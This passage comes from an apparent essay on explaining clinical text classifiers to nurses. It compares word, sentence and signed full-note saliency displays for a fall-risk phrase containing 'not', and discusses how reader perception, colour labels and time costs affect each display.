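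The last benefit is doubtful for negated phrases. The phrase "at risk for fall" gets a score of +1/2 with classifier B, the invented classifier that handles "not" correctly. A nurse who saw this score would expect the predicted risk to drop if the phrase were removed, but B already puts the risk at 0.

The two sides agree more about what to do with a strange explanation. Cinà and colleagues want clinicians to report suspicious cases so that developers can look for wider faults, which fits Ghassemi's call for audits. A nurse who reports a highlighted negated phrase does not need to know why it was highlighted, because a developer can investigate by deleting "not" and running the classifier again. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the prediction, to reduce automation bias.

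### Isolated words, whole sentences or the full note

The display determines whether a reader could notice the problem. The table shows what three displays would colour for classifier A, which ignores "not", and for classifier B, if the fall sentence were the only evidence in the note.

| Display | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated words that raise the risk | "at risk for fall" | "at risk for fall" |
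| Whole sentences, scored by deleting each one | The full sentence, as evidence of risk | Nothing |
| Full note, Shapley values with both signs | "at risk for fall" as evidence of risk | "at risk for fall" as evidence of risk, "not" as evidence against it |

Highlighting isolated words is the worst choice, because the reader can't see the denial or the difference between the classifiers. Scoring the whole sentence avoids having to divide credit between "not" and the phrase, but it works only if the score measures the sentence's effect on the output. The attention weights used by Feng and colleagues do not measure that effect.

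Showing both signs in the full note gives the most detail, but readers may misjudge the colours. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colouring of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems to readers, and they question whether displays should colour single words. They also cite earlier findings that word length distorts readers' judgements. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) suggests that this is partly because longer words have a larger coloured area. "Not" has three letters and would sit near a four-word phrase in the opposite colour, so a reader could easily underrate it.

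The LIME display in Hou and Wang's survey came close to this design, since it showed the full note and used two colours. Six participants called the colours intuitive, although nine liked the attention display's single colour for its simplicity. The two colours need plain labels such as "raises risk" and "lowers risk", because "positive" meant death in that model and a nurse could easily misread it.

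Extra detail also takes time. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a heatmap and written reasons. One of Hou and Wang's participants said that highlights save time and that written reasons would suit less hurried settings. For a long record, a display could colour whole sentences first and show the signed word scores only when a nurse selects a sentence.
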